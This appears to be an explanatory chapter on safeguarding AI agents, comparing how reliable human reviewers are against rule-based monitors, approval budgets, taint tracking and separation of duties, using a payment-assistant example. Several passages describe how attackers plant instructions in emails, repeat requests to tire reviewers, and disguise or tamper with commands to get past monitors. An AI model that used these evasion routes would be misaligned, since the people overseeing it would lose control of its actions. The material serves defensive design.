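Sometimes nobody has to write a new specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool that translates Rocq code into Lean, derives the specification from the original code, and requires the translation to match it. This works well when people already trust the original code, but any fault in that code becomes part of the requirement.

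Developers can also test a specification by making faulty copies of the program and counting how many the specification rejects. In the letter-swapping example, *Spec-Harness* reports scores on this test of 0.09 for the specification that required nothing, 0.36 for the weak one and 0.94 for an exact one. Another test compares the specification with a real system. The October project also produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it followed a formal description of the language. OpenNET reports that the interpreter and standard Python gave the same result on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, and that the differences were known edge cases.

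These checks don't replace a reader who knows what the software is for. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work moves to the specification and its assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with specifications, but the results from Wang and colleagues support their argument.

The reader can skip the proof and most of the notes that help the verifier through the code, because the verifier checks those. The reader still needs to read the postconditions, any conditions on the input, the definitions these use, and the axioms. Conditions on the input are easy to overlook. For example, if the specification of a payment program applies only to invoices in euros, the proof doesn't cover an invoice in dollars.

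The person who knows the requirement often can't read formal notation. In the payment example, that person works in accounts. A developer can turn the specification into concrete cases and ask that person about each one, for example whether two invoice lines of 6,000 euros should be paid immediately or wait for approval.

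## How reliable is a human reviewer as a checkpoint?

An earlier example assumed that the person who approves the payment assistant's larger payments catches nine in ten bad ones. In most experiments that measured this, reviewers caught far fewer.

### Approving, supervising and sampling

Organisations use the phrase "human in the loop" for three jobs. An approver accepts or refuses each action before it happens, as the clerk does with payments above 10,000 euros. A supervisor watches a running system and steps in when something looks wrong. An auditor examines a sample of the work afterwards.

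Only the approver makes the system wait. A supervisor has to notice a problem and step in before the damage is done, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. An auditor is too late to stop a payment but can estimate how often bad ones go out. If an auditor picks 300 of last year's 50,000 payments at random, examines them properly and finds nothing wrong, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1% for the rate of bad payments. But if one payment in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including a bad one.

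People also drift from one oversight role into another. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners watch an agent more or less closely depending on the risk, their trust in it and how much time they have. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. An assurance case that relies on a supervisor may therefore be relying on someone who checks only some of the agent's work, with no plan for choosing what to check.

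### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why supervising a machine is hard. Designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator to do whatever they could not automate, including watching the automation. The operator has to judge whether the computer is working correctly, although the designers installed it because it does the job better than the operator.

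Skills also fade without practice, so operators are at their weakest when the automation fails and they have to take over. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can watch effectively for a rare event for only about half an hour. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the most spending on operator training.

The payment assistant could have the same effect. A clerk who enters invoices all day learns what each supplier usually charges and when. After two years of approving the assistant's proposals, the clerk may no longer notice an odd one.

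Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, makes human reviewers less reliable. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. A clerk makes an error of commission by approving a payment that the assistant wrongly recommends, and an error of omission by missing a duplicate invoice because the assistant didn't flag it.

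### Doctors and wrong advice

Medicine has some of the best experiments on automation bias, because researchers can plant an error in the advice and know the right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. That half scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other half.

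The effect occurred even though all of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, and even though they were free to ignore its suggestions. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted the suggestions.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this more directly. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

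Neither experiment had a group without AI advice, so they can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included this comparison. Correct advice made the right decision much more likely, and incorrect advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

AI advice that is usually good can raise a doctor's average score while making the doctor worse at catching bad advice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found that clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources and between 82% and 85% with an AI system. The AI scored 87% on its own, so its advice was usually worth following. That is a good reason to use it, but an assurance case needs evidence of what clinicians do when the AI is wrong.

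Human reviewers can miss serious errors in AI-written drafts. In an experiment reported in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians checked 18 AI-written replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. One reply treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug, and only five physicians noticed. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians in the same experiment missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. One physician corrected all four, yet 90% of the group called the drafts trustworthy.

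These were all simulations, and real practice may differ. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. They took this as evidence that doctors were not simply adopting its assessments. But the comparison did not measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes the doctors caught.

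### People who review code and agents

The largest experiment on approving an agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. Its coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked the user before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why an AI classifier now makes most of those decisions. In the experiment, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

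The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful with a live database. Still, the test was easy in one respect, because the command was openly dangerous. The testers also refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so they added little to it.

People did better when the requests they judged were less technical. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One, for example, was posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions.

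*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to agent requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv, a file it built from the raw invoices. Participants refused 45% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary approval prompt and 76% with the best of the four displays tested.

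Labelling output as AI-written doesn't reliably make people examine it on its merits. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, gave 125 students and professionals pairs of security fixes, all written by AI. After participants chose one, the researchers falsely told them that a human had written one of the pair. Most ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few said its origin was the reason. Judging a fix by its origin makes a reviewer less useful as a checkpoint, whether the bias is against AI or in its favour.

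*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants deferred no more to an algorithm's prediction than to an equivalent one from a human expert when other information contained warning signs. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them warier. Because the experiments measured deference relative to a human expert, they don't show how often officials catch errors.

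### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported a few months earlier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people approve prompts without reading them.

An assurance case needs the share of harmful requests that reviewers refuse, which can't be worked out from their approval rate alone. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses only that one and approves 99.9%, while a reviewer who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. A reviewer who approves 97% refuses 30 requests, of which at least 29 are harmless and may have been refused because the user changed their mind or wanted the work done differently. The harmful request could be among those 30 or among the 970 approved.

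Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, so they do object when they have something meaningful to judge. Plans are also easier to disagree with, since a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wants. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have at some point either bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. The approval rate leaves out the requests that these settings suppress.

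*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also authorises whatever code is in the script. *Let the Agent Do It?* advises designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

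### One harmful request in 1,000

When harm is rare, even a good reviewer spends nearly all the time on harmless requests. Suppose a reviewer performs as well as Hossain's participants did with the best display. They refused 76% of unsafe requests, but also 14% of legitimate ones. With one harmful request in 1,000, the expected results are:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1 | 999 |
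| Refused | 0.76 | 142 |
| Approved | 0.24 | 857 |

The reviewer wrongly refuses almost 190 requests for each harmful one stopped. A typical decision took 33 seconds in the experiment, so reading all 1,000 requests takes about nine hours. Colleagues will complain about the wrong refusals, and the reviewer will probably respond by approving more requests, which also lets more harmful ones through.

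In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Later work by the same laboratory found that when targets were rare, people could still tell images with a target from images without one as well as before, but were more willing to answer that nothing was there.

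Most experiments on AI oversight make harmful cases far more common than they are at work:

| Reviewers | How common bad cases were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Testers using Claude Code | One per session | 14% |
| Physicians checking draft replies | 4 of 18 | 33% |
| Radiologists with suggested ratings | 12 of the last 40 | 20% to 46%, rising with experience |
| Yan's participants, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
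| Hossain's participants | 6 of 12 | 45% to 76%, depending on the display |

The tasks in this table differ too much to prove that rarity caused the low scores. But a company whose approver sees one bad payment in 1,000 has no good reason to assume that the approver will reach the 76% at the bottom of the table.

### What makes review work

Better information had the clearest effect in these experiments. Hossain and colleagues gave each group a different display. People who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. The rate was lowest, at 24%, when the display contained the same facts as the log but stated the consequence in a sentence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The study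 was too small to establish that this last improvement was real.

The two most detailed displays took their facts from a trusted recorder that does not use the agent's own account of its work. The study included no display based on that account, so its results show the value of the information more than the value of its source. The argument for an outside source is that a reviewer who reads only the model's summary is relying on the model.

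Reviewers can still miss problems when they have more detail. In Hossain's study, people approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, with both the log and the best display. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new display to help people find errors in an agent's work. The display increased their confidence, especially when they were wrong.

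Human review takes time, which limits how much one person can check. Hossain's participants took a median of 16 seconds per decision with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the best display. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. At that pace, a clinician who did nothing else could edit about 106 drafts in an eight-hour day. None of these experiments varied only the time available, so we can't tell from them how much an extra minute would improve accuracy.

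Expertise helps, as the radiologists' results show, but the most experienced still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. It also has to be the right kind of expertise. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) gave 44 professional developers security-related programming tasks, with and without an AI assistant. None wrote a fully secure program either way. Few considered security while using the assistant, even though the researchers had said they would evaluate it.

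The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers catch less when they see more prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain this drop, but the people who got through 50 prompts may also have been approving quickly from the start. Yan reduced the number of prompts in two ways and found no benefit. When a model handled routine actions, participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18 and blocked 54% of the overreach. When participants wrote standing rules beforehand, they saw about 11 prompts and blocked only 40%, largely because most of their rules told the assistant to ask, and they then said yes. A session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter.

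Authority to refuse has the least experimental support, because volunteers in a study can refuse without a supplier threatening to stop deliveries or a manager asking why the payment is late. Refusal also has to work technically, and it didn't when Summer Yue tried to stop her agent from her phone.

### Planted cases and judging first

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting harmful requests among the real ones. Anthropic did this in its experiment and, as a precaution, ensured that approving the dangerous text never ran it. If the clerk in the payment example refuses all 60 planted payments, the 3/n rule puts the miss rate below about 5% for payments like those. The planted payments have to resemble real fraud, and the clerk must not be able to recognise them by their style.

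Planting test cases may also improve reviewers' performance. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets. Most failed, but brief retraining periods with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked. Nobody has shown that this carries over to approving payments, but it is easy to try.

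Another common proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Everett and colleagues tested both orders with 70 clinicians. Those who judged first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. However, the clinicians who saw the AI's answer first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

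That result doesn't show whether judging first protects against wrong advice, because the researchers did not plant any. Unexpectedly, the AI, which was supposed to analyse the case independently, often repeated the clinician's answer when it had been given it. Its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases where the clinician went first, compared with 3% where the AI went first. A company that wants two separate judgements must withhold the reviewer's answer from the model, as well as the model's from the reviewer.

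Warnings attached to individual suggestions look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with AI advice that was wrong in three. Those who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each suggestion scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. But the rating came from three other AI models, so the warning is partly a guardrail, and it will mislead the reviewer if those models share the first one's mistake. The AI's own explanations are less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

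A second AI can also narrow what a reviewer looks at. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers look for planted faults in programs, sometimes starting from a review written by ChatGPT. Developers with the AI review concentrated on the lines it mentioned. They found a greater number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they saved no time.

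### Shifting blame or exercising judgement

Critics argue that human checkpoints mainly provide someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this and developed it in a 2019 article. A person with little control over an automated system absorbs the responsibility when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A developer who approves a destructive command after fifty harmless ones fits the description. If reviewers stop 14% of dangerous commands, the other 86% go ahead with a record that a person authorised them, which leaves the organisation only slightly safer but able to blame the developer.

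Defenders of human review reply that no rule can catch some harms, and that people do use judgement when a decision calls for it. In Yan's study, 88% of participants asked to approve or reject each action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few would mind. Only 35% let it read private messages. Those choices depend on what people care about, which is hard to write down in advance. Careful review can also remove most errors. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, though errors were common in those notes, so reviewers had reason to expect them.

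Critics of human review are right about rapid streams of technical prompts. Anthropic's experiment is strong evidence for this, even though the company has an interest in the result. Defenders of human review have the better argument when an expert makes a few consequential decisions with outside information and time to use it, but they don't yet have measurements to support it. None of these experiments combined all of those conditions with harm as rare as it is in most offices. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

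A good reviewer could catch the false invoice for resurfacing the car park. A clerk who phoned the site manager, using a number from the company's directory, would learn in a minute that nobody had done the work. But the clerk never sees the invoice because it is for only 8,400 euros.

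## How should rules and human approval be combined?

If the company dropped its rules and sent every payment to the clerk, the clerk would see the invoice for the car park, but also every attempt by a thief, who needs only one approval.

Suppose a reviewer misses a harmful request with probability m, and each decision is independent of the others. The chance of stopping all of k harmful requests is (1 − m)^k, so the chance that at least one gets through is:

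1 − (1 − m)^k

If a reviewer catches nine in ten requests, m is 0.1. A single request then gets through 10% of the time, at least one of ten gets through 65% of the time, and at least one of 25 gets through 93% of the time. At the 24% miss rate that Hossain and colleagues measured for their best display, at least one of ten requests gets through 94% of the time.

Real decisions aren't independent. A clerk who has refused the same payment three times may realise that something is wrong and switch the assistant off, which would make the formula too pessimistic. The formula is too optimistic if the clerk gets tired, or if the assistant rewords each request so that it looks new.

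### A simulation with an assumed reviewer

Aljumaily and colleagues added human approval to the simulation in which an attacker controls the model completely. They assumed how well the reviewer would perform and did not test this part with real people or real models. The simulated reviewer starts by catching 90% of harmful requests. This rate falls as harmless requests become more common, and by a further 7% with each earlier request from the attacker. In the simulation without a monitor, there are 0.6 harmless requests per task, and that workload alone reduces the share of harmful requests caught to 74%.

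They compared two triggers for asking the reviewer. The first requires approval for any action with a severity rating of 8 or more out of 10, such as changing a configuration. The second adds taint tracking. Once the agent has read untrusted content, any action rated 3 or more needs approval, which includes writing a report.

| Defence | Runs with a severe action | Average harm (0–10) | Requests per harmless task |
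|---|---|---|---|
| People and taint tracking, no monitor | 100% | 10.00 | 0.60 |
| Allow-list of tools, people and taint tracking | 54% | 5.92 | 0.57 |
| Hardened argument check, people and taint tracking | 2% | 1.70 | 0.56 |
| Strictest monitor alone | 0% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Strictest monitor, approval by severity | 0% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Strictest monitor, approval by severity and taint | 0% | 0.26 | 0.57 |

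Without a monitor, the attacker kept asking. Removing both kinds of fatigue from the simulation barely helped, since severe actions still got through in 92.6% of runs.

Requiring approval based on severity added nothing behind the strictest monitor because the monitor had already blocked every severe action that the user had not authorised, so the reviewer saw only authorised ones. Requiring approval based on taint helped because it covered actions that the monitor had to permit, such as writing the false report. When the researchers raised the taint threshold above 3, reports no longer needed approval and the benefit disappeared.

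Severity is still a useful trigger for approval if the policy may have gaps. With one rule in five missing, average harm was 1.62 with the monitor alone, 1.36 with approval by severity, and 0.80 with both triggers. With the strictest monitor, dropping the severity trigger cut approval requests by a third without increasing harm. With the hardened argument check, however, dropping it raised the rate of severe actions from 1.7% to 7.7% when taint tracking failed completely.

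The drop from 0.69 to 0.26 depends on how good the reviewer is assumed to be. Anthropic's testers caught about 14% of dangerous commands, and a reviewer with that catch rate would remove at most about an eighth of the remaining harm. I would rely on the order of the rows in the table more than on the numbers.

### Approval budgets

An approval budget limits k in the formula. After a fixed number of requests in one task, the system refuses the rest automatically. With people and taint tracking but no monitor, the simulation gave these results:

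| Approval budget | Runs with a severe action | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 98% | 99.5% |
| None | 100% | 99.5% |

The budget has to be very small to help much. Even with a budget of one, about one run in six still includes a severe action, so a company can't replace the monitor with people and a budget. Adding a budget of one to the strictest monitor, with both triggers, cut average harm from 0.24 to 0.04 and lowered the task completion rate by about half a percentage point.

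A budget limits how many chances an attacker gets, but it doesn't make the reviewer better at catching bad requests. It also resets with each task. If the payment assistant treats each invoice as a new task, an attacker who sends ten invoices gets ten budgets, and the chance that at least one is approved is 65% again. The company therefore also needs to limit requests per vendor or per day. Aljumaily and colleagues recommend a rate limit as well as a budget.

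### Rules first, then people

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sets out the usual order. Rules that prohibit actions come first and override everything else. Rules that approve low-risk actions come next, and a person decides on the remaining actions.

*Trident* (2026) describes a similar agent system. An administrator writes a root policy that covers every task, and a model writes a narrower policy for the current task before the agent reads any untrusted data. If a proposed action breaks the root policy, the monitor refuses it without asking anyone. If the action satisfies the root policy but falls outside the task policy, the monitor normally asks the user.

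In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email and pay the invoice. A planted line gives a new bank account, and the root policy forbids paying it, so the user never sees that request and can't approve it by mistake. The caterer might also ask for a small damage fee, payable to its registered account. The task policy allows only one payment, so the monitor asks the user to approve the second. An approval covers only that exact payment, once.

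Rules also reduce the number of approvals people have to give. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports how many approvals agents needed to complete tasks in AgentDojo. With one model, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action needed about 48 in total. An agent that could skip asking when data labels showed an action was safe needed 32, and FIDES, the Microsoft system that hides untrusted text from the planning model, needed 19. All three completed about the same share of tasks.

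They also measured how many tasks each agent could finish within a given number of approvals. With no approvals, the three agents finished 24%, 36% and 50% of tasks. A fourth agent, which knew the rules and planned with them in mind, finished 59%. The researchers assumed that reviewers would stop every attack, so these figures measure workload and not the quality of review.

Another way to reduce the number of approvals is to have the user endorse data. If an email contains ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user overlooks it, the agent can carry it out without asking again.

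People are most useful where the rules can't settle a case. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that can return "unknown" when its records are incomplete, as well as "allowed" or "violation". When it blocked both violations and unknowns, the number of attack runs in which one agent did something unauthorised fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, without any human decisions. The researchers suggest, but did not test, sending the unknown cases to a person with a statement of what evidence is missing.

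The payment assistant needs a more selective trigger than the one in the simulation. Every invoice comes from outside the company, so approval by taint would send all 50,000 a year to the clerk. At 33 seconds each, the median time with Hossain's best display, that is more than 450 hours of work, with no time to phone anybody. A better arrangement might be:

1. The program refuses any payment to an unregistered account, without asking the clerk.
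2. It pays invoices of up to 10,000 euros if the account, purchase order and delivery record all match.
3. It sends the rest to the clerk, including any invoice for work that no independent record confirms.
4. It refuses further requests automatically after two for the same invoice or five in a day from the same vendor.

The car-park invoice now reaches the clerk at step 3. The limits in step 4 are only examples, and the company would have to set its own from its records of how often legitimate invoices need a second request.

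### Separation of duties

Companies have long required one employee to prepare a payment and another to approve it. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, applied the same principle to agents that run commands on a computer, dividing the work among four roles:

- The planner, which is the agent, proposes an action.
- The policy gate applies fixed rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" means that a person has to approve the action, and if nobody answers in time, the gate refuses it.
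- The executor checks the approval again and runs the action.
- The auditor reviews the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The agent can't modify the gate, its rules or the log.

An approval applies only to the exact bytes that will run. The gate computes a digest, a short code that in practice changes whenever the file changes, and the executor recomputes it just before running the file. If the clerk approves a file that pays a supplier 12,000 euros and the agent then changes the amount to 120,000, the digests no longer match and the executor does not run the file. The executor also records that it has used the approval, which prevents the agent from making the original payment twice.

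Jing tested successive versions of the system on 313 cases. Of 117 disguised attacks, such as commands that spell a protected file's location in an unusual way, 98.3% succeeded when the agent could run commands directly. Rules that matched the text of commands reduced this to 43.6%, and the full set of roles reduced it to 30.8%. Much of the protection came from adding an operating-system sandbox, which restricts where programs can write and reduced the success rate to 7.7%.

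The check on exact bytes made no difference to those attacks, because they don't change anything after approval. It raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3% on 31 attacks that tampered with approved actions or the approvals themselves. Making approvals single-use raised the share of reuse attempts blocked from 77.8% to 100%.

These figures don't measure how well people review, because Jing counted every "ask" as approved. The 7.7% also comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, five had an effect. That is a similar rate, but they were not the cases the model had predicted. One of them deleted a file on another drive, which the sandbox should have prevented.

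The main drawback was that the system refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox blocked them because its list of permitted folders was shorter than the gate's. A company could avoid many such refusals by making the two lists match.

Keeping the log also had drawbacks. When eight programs wrote to it at once, 31% of the records were lost. Making the programs take turns stopped the losses but made each write about four and a half times slower. Finding the oldest record in a log of 50,000 lines took 676 milliseconds, and still took 228 milliseconds after an improvement.

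Jing found four faults in the system by running attacks and none by reviewing the design. One made the gate refuse every request of certain kinds, which looked like strictness in the overall results. Another allowed approvals to be reused, which Jing discovered only when a test used the same one twice.

### After a refusal

A refusal is safe only if the system has a safe state to return to. For payments, the company can hold the money. For files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. Among the harms with a known outcome in the paper's collection of reports, 40% could not be fully reversed. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes.

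The agent also needs a way to proceed after an action is blocked. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the model learns why the classifier blocked the action and looks for a safer way to do the job. According to Anthropic, the system hands control to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the session if nobody is available. Explaining a refusal helps an agent that has made an honest mistake, but it can also help a hostile one get around the check. In *Trident*, the agent learns only that the action failed, and the monitor limits how many such answers untrusted data can influence.

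False alarms add up in the same way as missed attacks. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in a sample of its employees' real work. If every false alarm ended the session, a session with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of ending needlessly. Letting the agent try again reduces most false alarms to a short delay.

Missing records can make false alarms much more common. When Hossain and colleagues withheld some of the monitor's records, blocking every unknown case reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed to 77%, from 83% with complete records.

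People who keep running into refusals and prompts tend to weaken the rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Most of these users had rules broad enough to let the agent run almost anything, for example by allowing every Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes the same pattern with sandboxes. When a sandbox blocks legitimate work, the software offers to run the command outside it, and users turn the sandbox off after enough of these offers.

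A reviewer who approves everything also loosens a control, even if no setting changes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that an agent whose approvals are a formality has more autonomy than its configuration suggests. It recommends using planted test cases and recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

The company will need some exceptions, but it can limit who makes them and how long they last. In *Trident*, a user can request a new rule, such as one allowing further payments to a named vendor. The monitor checks the new rule against the root policy, which the user can't change, and deletes the new rule when the task ends.

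## How much does the independence of a check add?

A company can multiply the failure rates of its two payment checks only if the checks fail independently, meaning that a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the other. If two independent checks each miss one bad payment in 1,000, both miss only one in a million.

Suppose that 1% of bad payments are hard to spot, perhaps because the thief's company has almost the same name as a real supplier. Each check misses 10% of the hard ones and catches all the others, so it misses 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, of all bad payments. Even if the two checks miss hard payments independently of each other, both miss 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the one in a million that comes from multiplying their overall miss rates.

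### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority's answer. This was supposed to make software far more reliable, assuming the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted a version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 versions on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

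Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight versions failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson analysed was made by programmers from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain these faults.

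The experiment covered only one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless.

### Some cases are hard for every design

Eckhardt and Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985, which Littlewood and Miller extended in 1989. In these models, each case has a difficulty, which is the chance that a program written for the job will fail on it. If program A fails on a randomly chosen case, that case is probably one of the harder ones, so program B is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the resulting formula:

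P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θA, θB)

Here θA and θB are the difficulty of a case for each program. The last term, their covariance, measures how much the same cases tend to be hard for both programs. For the two payment checks, the product is 0.000001 and the covariance is 0.000099, so the covariance accounts for 99% of the joint failures.

Using different methods for the two checks can reduce the covariance, which could be zero or even negative if the payments that are hard for a clerk are easy for a program. But the covariance for a particular pair of checks has to be measured. By the 3/n rule, showing that a pair fails together at most once in a million takes about three million trials without a joint failure, which is the testing that multiplying the two failure rates was supposed to avoid. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*,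 a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, likewise concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs.

### Littlewood and Rushby's theorem

Littlewood and Rushby found a type of system for which multiplying is valid. One of them had helped assess Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Its reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. It was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. It was simple enough that its engineers might have claimed it had no design faults.

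A regulator might accept high confidence in such a claim, but not certainty. Littlewood and Rushby therefore use two different kinds of probability:

- **pA** is the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand.
- **pB** is the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail.

"Fail" covers only the critical failures that the safety case is about, such as not shutting down the reactor when necessary. On any demand, there are four possibilities:

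| Channel A on this demand | Channel B | Does the system fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Perfect | No |
| Succeeds | Imperfect | No |
| Fails | Perfect | No |
| Fails | Imperfect | Possibly |

Only the last row matters. Littlewood and Rushby make the most pessimistic assumption about it, which is that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

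= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

= pA × pB

The third line would be wrong for two failure rates. If B fails on a demand, that demand is probably hard, so A is more likely to fail on it too. But B is either perfect or imperfect before any demand arrives, and this doesn't change from one demand to the next, so learning that B is imperfect doesn't indicate whether this demand is hard.

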